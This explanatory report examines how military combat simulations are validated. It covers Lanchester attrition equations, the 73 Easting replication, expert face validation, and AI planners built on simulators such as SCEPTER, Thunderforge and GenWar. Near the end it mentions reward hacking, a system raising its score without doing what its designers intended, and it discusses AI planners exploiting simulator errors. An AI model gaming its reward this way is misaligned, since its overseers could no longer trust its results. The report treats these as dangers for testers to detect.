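| | US general instruction | US operational-test manual | GM-VV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The service or agency that uses the simulation | The service's operational test agency, with oversight by DOT&E | The nation or organisation that uses the simulation |
| Is it binding? | Yes | Yes, for the tests it covers | No |
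| Statistical evidence | No fixed method | Justified sample sizes and estimates of uncertainty | Methods chosen to suit the project and its risks |

GM-VV is much looser about statistics than the American manual for operational tests. In Voogd's account, design of experiments is one of several techniques a project may use, along with risk analysis and methods for developing a referent. A team using GM-VV could apply every statistical test in the American manual, or it could rely mainly on expert opinion if it judged the risk to be low.

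NATO and American practice differ less for a staff that compares war plans under the general American instruction, since both tie approval to an intended use and let the amount of checking vary with the risk. GM-VV does not require the staff to accredit the model or keep records, but its tree helps more with the reasoning by showing how each piece of evidence supports the decision. An American record can list the evidence and the decision without explaining that connection. The two would work well together, and the American instruction does not prevent a service from including a GM-VV argument in its accreditation report.

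Nations also have their own guidance. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, has written guidance on verification and validation that includes a chapter on common analytical pitfalls and a short discussion of the limits of what can be known.

### Simulations that contain AI

NATO appears to have published little on how to validate a simulation that contains AI, although it held an AI-enabled wargame in November 2025. GM-VV is general enough to apply to such a simulation, but some of the evidence would be hard to get.

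Suppose a neural network now commands Red's launchers in the strait. The team can still use the film of Red's exercises to check whether the simulated crews drive off at the right speed. The film is much less useful for checking whether a real commander would hold back half his missiles for the second hour, as the network has learned to do. The team could ask former officers whether this looks plausible, a method known as face validation. But the officers would judge only a few battles, and the network might behave differently in others.

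Retraining the network creates a further problem because it can change Red's behaviour throughout the simulation at once. The tree would help by showing that the evidence on crossing times is still valid, but that every claim that depended on the old Red commander needs checking again.

Using an AI as the Blue planner changes the list of risks even if the simulator stays the same. The assumption that launchers stand still may matter little to a staff officer who would never consider sending out decoy boats, but an AI planner may try decoys in its first thousand attempts. The team would therefore need to redo a risk ranking written for the officer, and could no longer leave out an assumption on the grounds that no sensible plan would depend on it.

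## How well have models of battles and campaigns matched real wars?

Combat models have reproduced the losses in some single battles fairly well, but only after analysts took the weather, the weapons and the route of almost every vehicle from the historical record. They have matched whole campaigns less well. Many models use the same family of equations to calculate attrition, the gradual loss of people and equipment in combat. In one of the best-recorded campaigns of the Second World War, these equations account for only about 30% of the daily variation in losses, and versions that contradict each other fit the data about equally well.

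Validators have little evidence to check campaign models against. The team checking the F-35 simulator could fly the real aircraft over a test range, but nobody can refight a campaign with one condition changed. Day-by-day records from both sides of a campaign are also very rare (Bracken, 1995, *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*).

### The Lanchester equations

The attrition equations are named after Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who worked on them during the First World War. Let B be the strength of the Blue force and R the strength of the Red force. In their general form, the equations are:

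dB/dt = −a × R^p × B^q

dR/dt = −b × B^p × R^q

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two forces shrink. The number a measures how effectively Red destroys Blue, and b how effectively Blue destroys Red. The exponent p controls how much a side's losses depend on the size of the enemy force, and q how much they depend on the side's own size.

In the **square law**, p is 1 and q is 0, so Blue's losses depend only on how many Red weapons are firing. This suits aimed fire, where every shooter can find a target. In the **linear law**, both exponents are 1. This suits fire into a general area, where a shell is more likely to hit something when there are more targets. In the **logarithmic law**, p is 0 and q is 1, so a side's losses depend only on its own size.

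Suppose 1,000 Blue tanks meet 600 equally effective Red ones. Dividing one side's loss equation by the other's and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant throughout the fight. Under the square law, that quantity is B² − R², which starts at 1,000,000 − 360,000 = 640,000. When Red has no tanks left, Blue has √640,000 = 800. Under the linear law, B − R stays constant, so the two sides lose tanks one for one and Blue finishes with 400. Under the logarithmic law, both sides always lose the same percentage of their tanks.

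| Law | p | q | Blue tanks lost by the time Red has lost 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 146 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | 500 |

The choice of law also changes which plan is best. Suppose Blue can catch Red's tanks in two groups of 300 and fight them one after the other. This cuts Blue's total losses from 200 to about 94 under the square law, but Blue loses 600 either way under the linear law. An AI planner trained on the square law would therefore learn to divide the enemy, while one trained on the linear law would have no reason to.

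The logarithmic law would lead a planner to absurd decisions. Under that law, Red's losses do not depend on Blue's numbers, so the planner could send one Blue tank instead of a thousand and expect it to do the same damage.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Two databases made it possible to test these laws day by day. One covers the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, and the other covers the 1943 battle of Kursk between German and Soviet forces. According to Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, the Ardennes database was completed in 1989 and the Kursk one in 1996.

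Bracken fitted four versions of the equations to the Ardennes data for 15 December 1944 to 16 January 1945. He combined weighted numbers of soldiers, tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery into a single strength for each side. His results favoured the linear law.

In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), Fricker reached a different conclusion about the same campaign. He used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and estimated the parameters by linear regression. Neither the linear nor the square law fitted the data, but he found support for the logarithmic law. He interpreted this to mean that a side's chance of destroying a target stayed roughly constant regardless of the opposing force's size.

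In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) searched systematically through combinations of parameters for both battles. They measured fit with R², which is 1 if an equation accounts for all the variation in daily losses and 0 if it does no better than the average. For the Ardennes, R² was around 0.3 and differed little between the laws. No law with constant values of a and b fitted either battle very well.

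Various laws fitted about equally well, which Lucas and Turkes say is why earlier studies disagreed. To see how laws can fit equally well, suppose both sides lose 10% of their strength over two weeks. The square and logarithmic laws predict that daily losses will fall by 10%, and the linear law predicts a fall of 19%. If real losses double on days when one side attacks and halve when it rains, nobody will be able to see the difference between 10% and 19%. The laws' predictions differ clearly only when one side is close to destruction, and large armies rarely fight that long.

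The result also depends on which forces the analyst counts. In *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), Lucas and Dinges counted only the forces at Kursk that were fighting each day. The linear law then had an R² of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29. The laws fit much better when forces are counted this way, and the square law looks like a poor choice for Kursk. But a planner would have to know in advance which units would fight on which day, which depends on both commanders' decisions.

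Adding such decisions to the equations has the same drawback. Chen and Chu improved the fit to the Ardennes in *Applying Lanchester's linear law to model the Ardennes campaign* (2001) by including the moment when a side shifted between defence and attack. A planner has to guess that moment, because it is known only afterwards. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019, revised 2024) divides the forces more finely, attributing tank losses to artillery as well as to enemy tanks. This is more realistic, but it requires estimating more parameters from the same few days of fighting.

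All these studies measure how well an equation fits the same days that the analysts used to choose its parameters, and getting a good fit this way is easier than prediction. It would not count as validation under the Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational tests, which says testers may not validate a simulation with the data used to fit it. A harder test would be to estimate the parameters from the Ardennes and predict the losses at Kursk.

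Theory also gives reason to doubt that one attrition law holds at every level of combat. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat*, assumed that the square law governed each small fight in an imaginary war and asked whether it also governed the whole war. The answer depended on how quickly commanders learned what was happening, decided what to do and moved their forces, compared with how long a breakthrough battle lasted. A campaign model that takes its attrition law from small engagements could therefore be wrong even if the law is accurate for those engagements.

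### The Battle of 73 Easting

The best-documented attempt to match a simulation with a recent battle concerns 73 Easting, a tank battle in Iraq on 26 February 1991 named after a line on the map. Three troops of an American armoured cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a storm of sand and rain. The Americans won easily, with 65 tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles against 91 comparable Iraqi vehicles.

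Soon after the Battle of 73 Easting, researchers collected data on the battlefield and interviewed participants. Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, used these data to refight the battle in Janus, a simulation that represents individual vehicles and weapons. They entered each recorded vehicle's position to within about five metres and programmed the American vehicles to follow their historical routes. With a few exceptions, these vehicles were in the right place at the right time.

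Christenson and Zirkle expected to have to adjust the simulation, because Iraq's larger force seemed likely to inflict more losses in it than it had in reality. To their surprise, the simulated vehicle losses on both sides were close to the real ones without adjustment. These were averages over only three runs, because there was no money for more.

Ammunition use matched less well. The simulated Americans fired 107 anti-tank missiles, compared with 80 in the real battle, and 477 tank rounds, compared with 125. Christenson and Zirkle attributed the extra tank rounds partly to a lack of data on the depleted-uranium round that American tanks had used, which meant their simulated crews needed more shots per kill. They had also included 21 empty earth banks as false targets. A separate Army simulation of the battle, which left out the false targets, predicted 102 tank rounds.

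A staff might have predicted its tank losses well with this version of Janus, but it would have sent far too many shells if it had used the model to plan ammunition supply.

Christenson and Zirkle next changed the conditions to see what had decided the simulated battle:

| Change to the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Iraqi vehicles all face the American attack | Little change; a heavy American victory |
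| Clear weather | Nearly equal losses |
| Clear weather, and Iraqi vehicles face the attack | Nearly 20 fewer Iraqi losses than in clear weather alone; American losses unchanged |
| Both sides have thermal sights | Nearly two American vehicles lost for each Iraqi one |
| Both sides have thermal sights, and Iraqi vehicles face the attack | About 65 of 67 American vehicles lost |

Thermal sights, which detect heat, worked at 1,500 metres or more in the storm, while ordinary optical sights worked only to a few hundred. Only the Americans had thermal sights, so in the simulation they usually fired before the Iraqis could see them. This is a believable explanation of the real battle, and participants reported much the same thing.

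However, the match with history supports only the first step of this reasoning. The simulation was compared with one real battle, fought in bad weather with thermal sights on one side. There was no clear-weather battle to compare with the second row of the table, or battle between equally equipped forces to compare with the fourth. Christenson and Zirkle warned that the clear-weather result "says nothing" about how the real battle would have gone, because American commanders would have used aircraft and different tactics. An AI planner searching for a better way to fight would mostly explore these unvalidated variations.

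The exercise was also limited because Christenson and Zirkle took the routes from the record. It tested how well Janus represented finding and shooting at targets, but not whether Janus could predict where either side would go, which is what a planner has to decide.

Janus matched live exercises less well. Tanks in the simulation engaged each other at longer ranges than tanks in an Army field test. Another version of Janus made American and Soviet-type anti-tank missiles much more lethal than they were in exercises at the Army's National Training Center. These errors would favour plans that rely on long-range fire.

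Daniels and Petty (2012), in *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model*, recreated the battle in VR-Forces, a commercial simulation. They reproduced the starting positions, formations and routes, and modified the simulation's weapon and vehicle parameters. The recreation tests the simulation only if the modified parameters came from data other than the battle's losses.

### Forecasts of the Gulf War

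Forecasts made before the fighting in the 1991 Gulf War can be compared with the outcome. The Dupuy Institute, which builds historical combat databases, cites two of them. Joshua Epstein published a briefing paper at the Brookings Institution in December 1990 with the subtitle "What Price Victory?". In the Chicago Tribune of 15 January 1991, John Mearsheimer argued that the United States could win decisively. On 28 February the same newspaper ran a column by Mike Royko headed "Most Experts Really Blew It This Time". American losses were far lighter than many experts had feared.

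A good model can produce a bad forecast, because every forecast also depends on guesses about the conditions, such as the weather, the plan of attack and how many Iraqi crews would fight. Someone who had simulated 73 Easting in Janus in December 1990, assuming clear weather, would have predicted nearly equal losses, even though the same simulation later matched the battle. Rerunning the forecast after the war with the true conditions separates the two sources of error. If the error disappears, the guesses caused it.

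The distinction is of limited help to a planner, though, because even a perfect model of tank combat would have given a bad forecast if its user did not know that many Iraqi crews would be out of their tanks when the Americans arrived.

### Morale, surprise and decisions

Those crews had apparently been sheltering in bunkers near their vehicles. After weeks of bombing, some seem to have thought they were under another air attack. Nobody knows how many were in the bunkers or how long they stayed there. In the Janus runs, every Iraqi vehicle had a crew ready to fight.

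The losses still matched. The thermal sights may have given the Americans such an advantage that it made no difference whether the Iraqi crews were in their vehicles. Or the crews' absence may have mattered, and another error in the simulation happened to offset it. The total losses are compatible with either explanation.

Trevor Dupuy, an Army colonel and military historian, tried to quantify surprise. According to The Dupuy Institute, his models classed it as complete, substantial or minor. Surprise increased the combat power of the side that achieved it, and its effect lasted three days, shrinking by a third each day. The analyst chose the class. This is reasonable for describing a past battle, but an analyst who already knows the result can choose the class that reproduces it. To choose a class before a battle, the analyst has to guess what the enemy will fail to notice.

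Davis and Blumenthal (1991) observed in *The Base of Sand Problem* that the raw ratio of forces had no relationship to the outcomes of past battles. The outcomes made sense once a model also accounted for terrain, preparation, organisation and training. But some of those values may be unknown until after the battle, so Davis and Blumenthal concluded that such models were sometimes better at describing battles than at predicting them.

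A model also needs a rule for when a force stops fighting. The Lanchester equations have no such rule, so the 600 Red tanks in the earlier example fight until none is left, and under the square law they destroy 200 Blue tanks. If Red gives up after losing 30% of its tanks, Blue loses only about 96. The assumption about when Red gives up therefore matters as much as many assumptions about weapons. Yet The Dupuy Institute knows of only two studies since 1954 on these breakpoints, the moments when a unit involuntarily stops attacking or defending.

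Models of commanders' decisions are harder to validate than models of weapons. A validator can fire the same type of missile forty times under similar conditions, but a commander does not face the same decision repeatedly, and if he did, he would learn from the first time. Fear, fatigue and orders also interact, so measuring each separately would not be enough. The National Academies' *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) judged that researchers were then a long way from a general-purpose model of human thinking, or of a military unit, that would be useful in any simulation.

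Some Army analysts wanted to validate only the physical parts of combat. The Dupuy Institute's *Physics-based Aspects of Combat* (2019) accepts this for comparing one weapon with another, but objects that units in combat always include people. Analysts who validate only the physics and then use the model to compare units are relying on unvalidated assumptions about those people. In a campaign model, these would include most of the assumptions that determine who wins.

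### How reliable are expert opinions?

Validators often use face validation when they have no suitable data. An Army pamphlet quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *face validation* (2019) describes this method as experts comparing a simulation with "their estimation of the real world".

Face validation can be a weak check, as it was for CAS, a tool for deciding the results of simulated combat. The Dupuy Institute's *Combat Adjudication* (2019) reports that its designers "face validated" CAS against several cases, including the Battle of 73 Easting and the 3:1 rule, which holds that an attacker needs at least three times the defender's combat power to succeed.

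At 73 Easting, the attackers had fewer armoured vehicles than the defenders and still won. A designer can reconcile the battle with the rule by giving each American vehicle more than four times the combat power of an Iraqi one. But if designers can choose that number after seeing the result, they can make almost any battle fit the rule. The rule is also a generalisation about past battles, so a model's agreement with it is weaker evidence for the model than agreement with measurements from a battle.

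In experiments reported in *Validating computational human behavior models*, Simon Goerger of the Naval Postgraduate School had experts rate how well people performed urban combat skills. The experts' biases had a statistically significant effect on their ratings. Statistical significance does not show how large the effect was, so an accreditation official cannot use this result to decide how far to discount an expert's opinion.

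The finding is still a warning for anyone who relies on expert judgment to validate a simulated commander. The experts in Goerger's experiments judged a limited set of skills. A campaign commander makes decisions over weeks, and few living experts have seen anyone do that in a major war. If two experts disagree about whether a simulated general is too cautious, they may have no data to settle the matter.

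Goerger also found that validators could reduce the effects of bias. In *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations*, he proposed borrowing techniques that evaluators use to assess real people. These techniques can make ratings more consistent, but experts can agree and all be wrong, particularly if they learned the same doctrine at the same schools.

### The "base of sand"

Davis and Blumenthal wrote their critique after a workshop in December 1989 with scientists from RAND, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. All the participants had built and used military models. The two men called the Defense Department's approach to combat models fatally flawed because the department spent heavily on computers and networks but showed far too little interest in whether the models were right.

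They described several ways a model could win acceptance without being compared with reality. A new model might have to give the same answers as the old one, only faster, so any error the two shared would go undetected. It might instead have to agree with the impressions of the most senior officer concerned, or show that an organisation's favourite weapon was effective.

Adding detail did not make the models accurate. Funding organisations preferred models that represented individual weapons, but these needed many more uncertain inputs, and some predicted loss rates far higher than any in history. Simpler models had errors too. Officers in war games wrongly concluded that certain regions were impassable, because the game gave each area of the map a single average type of terrain. They also concluded that attacks failed without a large numerical advantage, because many models underestimated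 the effects of surprise, speed and flank attacks.

An AI planner trained only in such a game would learn the same lessons, with no exercise or history book to contradict them.

In 1989, NATO wanted to know the smallest force that could defend its territory, to judge how far it could cut its armies. Estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the people presenting them did not at first mention the disagreement. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models in use dealt almost entirely with defence by American and allied forces. Davis and Blumenthal acknowledged that the military staffs planning the war might have had something better.

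Davis and Blumenthal wrote as insiders and argued from examples, without counting how many models were sound. Their critique also predates the current accreditation rules. The complaint was not new. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes John Stockfisch, who urged in a 1975 study for RAND that talent move from building models to collecting evidence. Davis and Blumenthal also cite him, along with a 1980 report by the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office.

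Checks against real campaigns appear to have remained uncommon. The manager of the Ardennes and Kursk databases writes for The Dupuy Institute that validation with historical data is "only very rarely done", though his organisation builds such databases and so has an interest in saying this. In another post, The Dupuy Institute reports that the Army's analysis centre used the Ardennes data in a validation effort, but that nobody used the Kursk data for one. The claim about Kursk appears to be wrong, since the references in *Putting the art before the force* include a 1998 report by the same Army centre called *Kursk operation simulation and validation exercise*. Even two exercises on battles of the 1940s would be a small basis for trusting models of modern campaigns.

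Davis and Blumenthal wanted a new Office of Military Science to pay for historical research, comparisons between models and better evaluation methods. They thought the sponsor of a study, rather than the new office, should judge whether a model suited that study, because central accreditation would cause "bureaucratic mischief". American practice still leaves that decision to the user.

### When is validation possible, and what if it isn't?

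Bigelow and Davis consider validation fairly straightforward when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data, but many military models have neither. Analysts then fill the gaps with their own judgement, which can be mistaken for a finding when it appears in the output. The title of Hodges and Dewar's validation framework, *Is it you or your model talking?*, describes this problem.

To test a model's predictions, validators need a situation that they can measure, that recurs often enough to provide many comparisons, and that keeps working the same way. If it changes, the model's past accuracy is little guide to how well it will predict the next case. A missile in flight meets these requirements. A launcher crew's reload time meets them reasonably well until the crew gets new equipment or comes under fire. A campaign meets them poorly because major wars are rare, their records are incomplete,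 and both sides change their weapons and methods after each one.

More computing power will not remove these obstacles. More measurement would help with some parts of a campaign model, such as movement rates, supply and weapon accuracy, but much less with an enemy commander's choices in a war that has not happened.

People who use such models reply that prediction was never their only purpose. Hodges defended several uses of models that nobody can validate. Davis and Blumenthal criticised the models but still wanted to keep them. They preferred to treat them as frameworks for organising what people know and exploring what they do not, and warned against treating them as "answer machines".

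The Lanchester equations can be useful despite their poor fit to real battles. Suppose a Red general argues that his 600 tanks can hold off 1,000 Blue ones because each of his is twice as effective. He is right under the linear law, which requires Red's tanks to be only 1.67 times as effective to fight Blue to a draw, but wrong under the square law, which requires them to be 2.78 times as effective.

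His argument depends on an unstated assumption about how the tanks will meet, which is clear even without knowing which law is true. If they fight in a narrow pass, where only a few on each side can fire at once, the linear result is more plausible. In open desert, where all of Blue's tanks can fire together, the square law is a better guess. His staff can now ask where the battle is likely to happen and whether Blue has a way around the pass.

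## Which simulators are AI planners built on now, and must they be accredited for that use?

Several military organisations are connecting AI planners to simulations, but their public descriptions cover speed in much more detail than validation. The published accounts of the American SCEPTER and GenWar projects and of NATO's first AI-enabled wargame contain no mention of a simulator being accredited for use by an AI planner. Accreditations may still exist, since some of this work is classified.

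In the United States, the general accreditation rules apply to a simulator once the Defense Department relies on it for a decision, even if an AI runs the simulator. The department's newer rules for testing AI leave out most AI planners.

### SCEPTER

SCEPTER, a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), comes closest to an AI searching for its own campaign plans. DARPA describes "unscripted" agents, which receive a goal and have to discover how to reach it (*SCEPTER*). The agency planned to spend $39 million over three years, according to *DARPA SCEPTER project seeks to develop battle planning for complex military engagements* (Keller, 2022). BAE Systems later won a $12 million contract for the second phase, according to *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

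SCEPTER's developers simplify existing models so that they run quickly. The agents search for plans in these simplified models, and a few of the best plans then go to more detailed simulators and human reviewers. DARPA reports speeds of 10,000 to 100,000 times real time with up to 10,000 simulated agents. At those speeds, the four-hour strait crossing would take 0.14 to 1.4 seconds, and one computer could run 60,000 to 600,000 crossings a day.

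The simplifications can change which plans look good. One of DARPA's methods adds up the effects of small groups of agents. Suppose a transport can shoot down four missiles at once. If six launchers each fire one missile at it in turn, it stops them all, but if they fire together, two get through. A model that calculates each launcher's effect separately and adds the results would predict no hits in either case, so a plan to sail past massed launchers would look safe.

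A detailed simulator could catch that mistake when checking the best plans, but it would never see a good plan that the fast model had already discarded. It would also miss any error that the two simulators share, which is likely when one is a simplified copy of the other. A human reviewer might object to a plan that depends on such an error, but DARPA acknowledges that people can review only a limited number of plans, so the programme is also developing automatic measures of plan quality.

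DARPA calls its simulators "trusted" without naming them or explaining why it trusts them. The evidence may not be public, because the agency planned to classify the second phase. Even if the detailed simulator is accredited, the simplified one would need its own accreditation.

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is intended for working headquarters. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced a prototype contract for it with the company Scale AI. The system combines Scale AI's agents with a Microsoft language model and Lattice, a software platform from the defence company Anduril (DefenseScoop, 2025). Its first users are the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which want help developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre of war (Defense One, 2025).

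The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". DIU's summary of the technology also refers to "AI-driven simulations", which could mean that an AI operates a conventional simulator or that the AI itself decides what happens in the simulated battle. Validators would need to know which, because comparing a conventional missile model with live firings is far easier than checking a language model's account of a battle.

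The Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, command official Bob Stephenson says Thunderforge uses modelling, simulation and assessment of courses of action.

An exercise is a sensible place to try an unproven planner because the staff can compare its plans with their own, and a bad plan kills no one. Winning the exercise would be limited evidence that the planner is good, because the exercise's simulated enemy might have the same errors as the planner's simulator.

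### AFSIM and the GenWar lab

GenWar Sim, one of the tools in the GenWar lab at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), uses the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM). Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes AFSIM as a common military tool for modelling weapons platforms and simulating conflicts that may involve several domains, such as air and sea.

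In GenWar Sim, a player describes a move in ordinary language, a language model translates it into instructions, and AFSIM calculates the result. AI players will also be able to propose moves and test them (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). One advantage is that the language model does not decide whether its own plan works. If it proposes firing a missile, AFSIM calculates whether the missile hits.

Benjamin Gien, who leads the GenWar Sim team, says AFSIM's results are "grounded in physics-based models". If those models have been validated for the scenario, there is good reason to trust the simulated flight of a missile, but not the simulated behaviour of Red's crews. An accreditation would therefore have to cover AFSIM's equations and the behaviour and data loaded into it for a given study.

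It would also have to cover the language model's translation of plain-English orders into AFSIM instructions. For example, a staff officer might type, "Send the decoys once the northern launchers have fired," and the model might write instructions that send them when any launcher fires. AFSIM may then correctly simulate a plan the officer didn't ask for.

Testers could look for such errors by giving the translator orders whose correct AFSIM instructions they already know. They could also have the software turn its instructions back into plain language for the officer to confirm. These checks matter more if the users are inexperienced, and Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* says the tool is suitable for "even novice users". A specialist who writes AFSIM instructions by hand is slower but more likely to notice that the decoys have left too early.

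The Air Force's WarMatrix similarly combines AI with existing models, while people keep control of planning and of decisions about game outcomes. Air Combat Command reports that players at one event completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours, and claims that physics-based modelling and simulation kept the outcomes "grounded in realistic operational conditions". As with AFSIM, physics can support this claim for the behaviour of weapons but not of commanders. The Air Force could check the claim through its own accreditation procedures, which cover simulations that it owns or manages.

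### Ender's Foundry and newer projects

The Pentagon made simulation for AI a priority in its strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). One of the strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects", Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and its links with development and operations. The strategy contains only one sentence about the project, names no simulator and sets no standard for validation.

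Another of the seven, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Each project was due to give its first demonstration with users within six months, by 9 July 2026.

A DARPA programme called DISCORD may be part of Ender's Foundry. A summary on the procurement site Govly links the two and says that teams from IDA and MITRE, two non-profit research organisations, are involved in evaluation. The solicitation, as reproduced by FedOps, calls for an AI that generates tactical options from live sensor data and detailed simulation.

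Live data could correct some errors quickly. If a drone films Red's launchers driving away, operators can update the simulation the same day. But the film would not show what Red will do next week or how Red would respond to a plan Blue has never tried. Live data are therefore likely to help more with short tactical decisions than with a campaign.

In *All Players*, a Defense Innovation Unit solicitation with a June 2026 deadline, the department said it "lacks the ability to rehearse, validate and iterate" operational plans at the necessary scale and speed. It wanted equipment that would let more than 100 people practise together in the Joint Simulation Environment, the simulator used for the F-35's operational test. People could use such a facility to try out AI-written plans, but far more slowly than an AI could produce them. The simulator's 2023 accreditation for testing the F-35 would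 not cover this use.

The same solicitation asks bidders for evidence that their technology can get "accreditation" within about 12 months, by which it means cybersecurity accreditation, such as an authorisation to operate. A system could have that approval even if its simulated launchers never move, so an official who hears that a simulator is accredited should ask which kind of accreditation it has.

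### When a language model plays the enemy or the referee

In some wargames, a language model is part of the simulation. It may play the enemy commander, or act as referee and decide what happens when two forces meet. Checking only the physical models is then not enough, because the language model also affects a plan's score.

| The language model's job | Possible error | How testers could look for it |
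|---|---|---|
| Referee with written rules | A destroyed launcher fires again | Use positions for which the rules give a known answer |
| Referee without written rules | The same attack gets different rulings for no reason | Repeat the question and compare the rulings with live data |
| Enemy commander | Red makes choices that a real commander would not | Compare its choices with records and expert opinion |

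NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which trains alliance headquarters, tried language models in a wargame called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* on 28 November 2025. According to the Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), it tried them at applying the rules, helping players, running a side without human control and creating scenarios.

In the first phase, AI played the whole game. It produced a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". In the second phase, people played with AI support, and the AI was better at teaching the game than at carrying out actions accurately. The organisers then gave it rules in a more structured format and reported significant improvements in how well it followed them and how clear its rulings were.

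These results suggest that a convincing story is poor evidence that a game followed its rules. A reader might find the account of the strait crossing believable and not notice that three launchers fired after being destroyed. Ordinary software could prevent such errors by keeping a list of surviving launchers and letting the language model handle only the conversation.

The centre's account gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the improved version still broke the rules. Even if the referee never broke them, that would be enough only for verification, because the rules themselves could be unrealistic.

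A simulated enemy commander is harder to check because there is no list of correct decisions. GenWar's tabletop tool uses AI agents as advisers and adversary leaders, and its developers hope to run perhaps hundreds of games within days and look for patterns. Suppose the same language model plays Red in 100 games, and Red backs down in 80 of them. The result measures how that model behaves under the instructions it was given. It doesn't show that a real Red commander has about an 80% chance of backing down.

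Using several language models would show whether the result depends on the choice of model. The models might still agree for a bad reason, such as having learned from the same published books about Red. Expert review of the decisions would have the weaknesses that Goerger found in face validation.

These games can still help a staff find possibilities it had overlooked. If the simulated commander holds back half his missiles for a second attack, Blue's staff can prepare for that without knowing how likely it is. Using the games to estimate probabilities or train a planner would require much stronger evidence.

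Model updates could also outpace validation. The Department of War wants the latest AI models deployed within 30 days of their public release. If validators needed eight weeks to study how a language model plays Red, a replacement could arrive before they finished, and their results would describe the old model. The simplest solution would be to keep the Red model fixed while updating the AI that advises Blue. The department's strategy does not make clear whether the 30-day target applies to models that serve only as simulated opponents.

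### The rules for testing AI

The Department of Defense's general instruction on simulations applies when a command uses simulated scores to choose between war plans, whether a person or an AI runs the simulation. It is less clear whether the instruction applies when a laboratory only wants to learn whether a search method works, although the results might also support a decision, such as whether to continue the programme.

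The Department of Defense also has a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). It took effect on the same day as the stricter manual for simulations in operational tests. Testers who use simulation to supplement live data on an AI must follow both that stricter manual and the general instruction. The AI manual does not create a separate accreditation for simulators that an AI will search or train in.

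The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", so it does not cover a planner that learned by fighting simulated battles or a language model that drafts campaigns. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these types of AI mature. For now, the main focus is supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "tank" or "truck".

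The exclusion does not exempt the simulator from the ordinary accreditation rules, but it leaves the planner without the manual's safeguard against testing an AI on material it has already seen. That safeguard requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data, includes unfamiliar conditions, and is not shown to the developers.

For software that recognises tanks, this could be a collection of new photographs. For a planner, the rule would need to cover the simulator as well as the scenarios, because new scenarios would not be enough if they all ran in the simulator it had trained in. Even if testers changed the weather, the coastline and the number of transports, the launchers would stay where they were.

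Leaving these types of AI out is arguably reasonable, because binding rules written before anyone knows how to test such systems could produce a lot of paperwork and little knowledge. But the department is developing the planners despite the exclusion, so their testers have to choose suitable methods themselves or look for advice elsewhere.

### What the guidebooks add

Some of that advice is in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system. The guidebook covers reinforcement learning briefly and leaves a fuller discussion to a later release. It also defers discussion of the problems of testing generative AI and more detailed advice on accrediting data and models.

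The guidebook does identify one of the main dangers, "reward hacking", in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. It calls detecting this a key job for testers of reinforcement learning. It also warns that average results can hide very bad ones. Standard test designs assume that performance changes smoothly between the conditions tested, but an AI may do well under every tested condition and fail badly somewhere between them.

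The guidebook suggests looking for such failures with automated tests in which each result determines what to try next. These can find weaknesses that a fixed list of trials would miss. However, the guidebook notes that all the available tools rely on testers already having an accredited simulated environment. Testers therefore cannot use these tools to establish that the simulator is right.

The guidebook gives less guidance on planners that search without learning. It treats conventional search techniques as "just software", for which ordinary software tests are sufficient. Those tests are sufficient for the program's code, but a search with no coding errors can still choose the decoy plan.

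A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September 2025. It covers military systems that act independently in the physical world, such as uncrewed vehicles. It recommends simulation and adversarial testing, among other methods, but excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". A planner that gives a general three possible campaigns is such an aid, though its testers can still borrow methods from the guidebook.

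### Is planning software a weapon or a purchase?

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires extra reviews before formal development and before fielding. According to the department's AI guidebook, the first review must confirm that there are plans to test the weapon's reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

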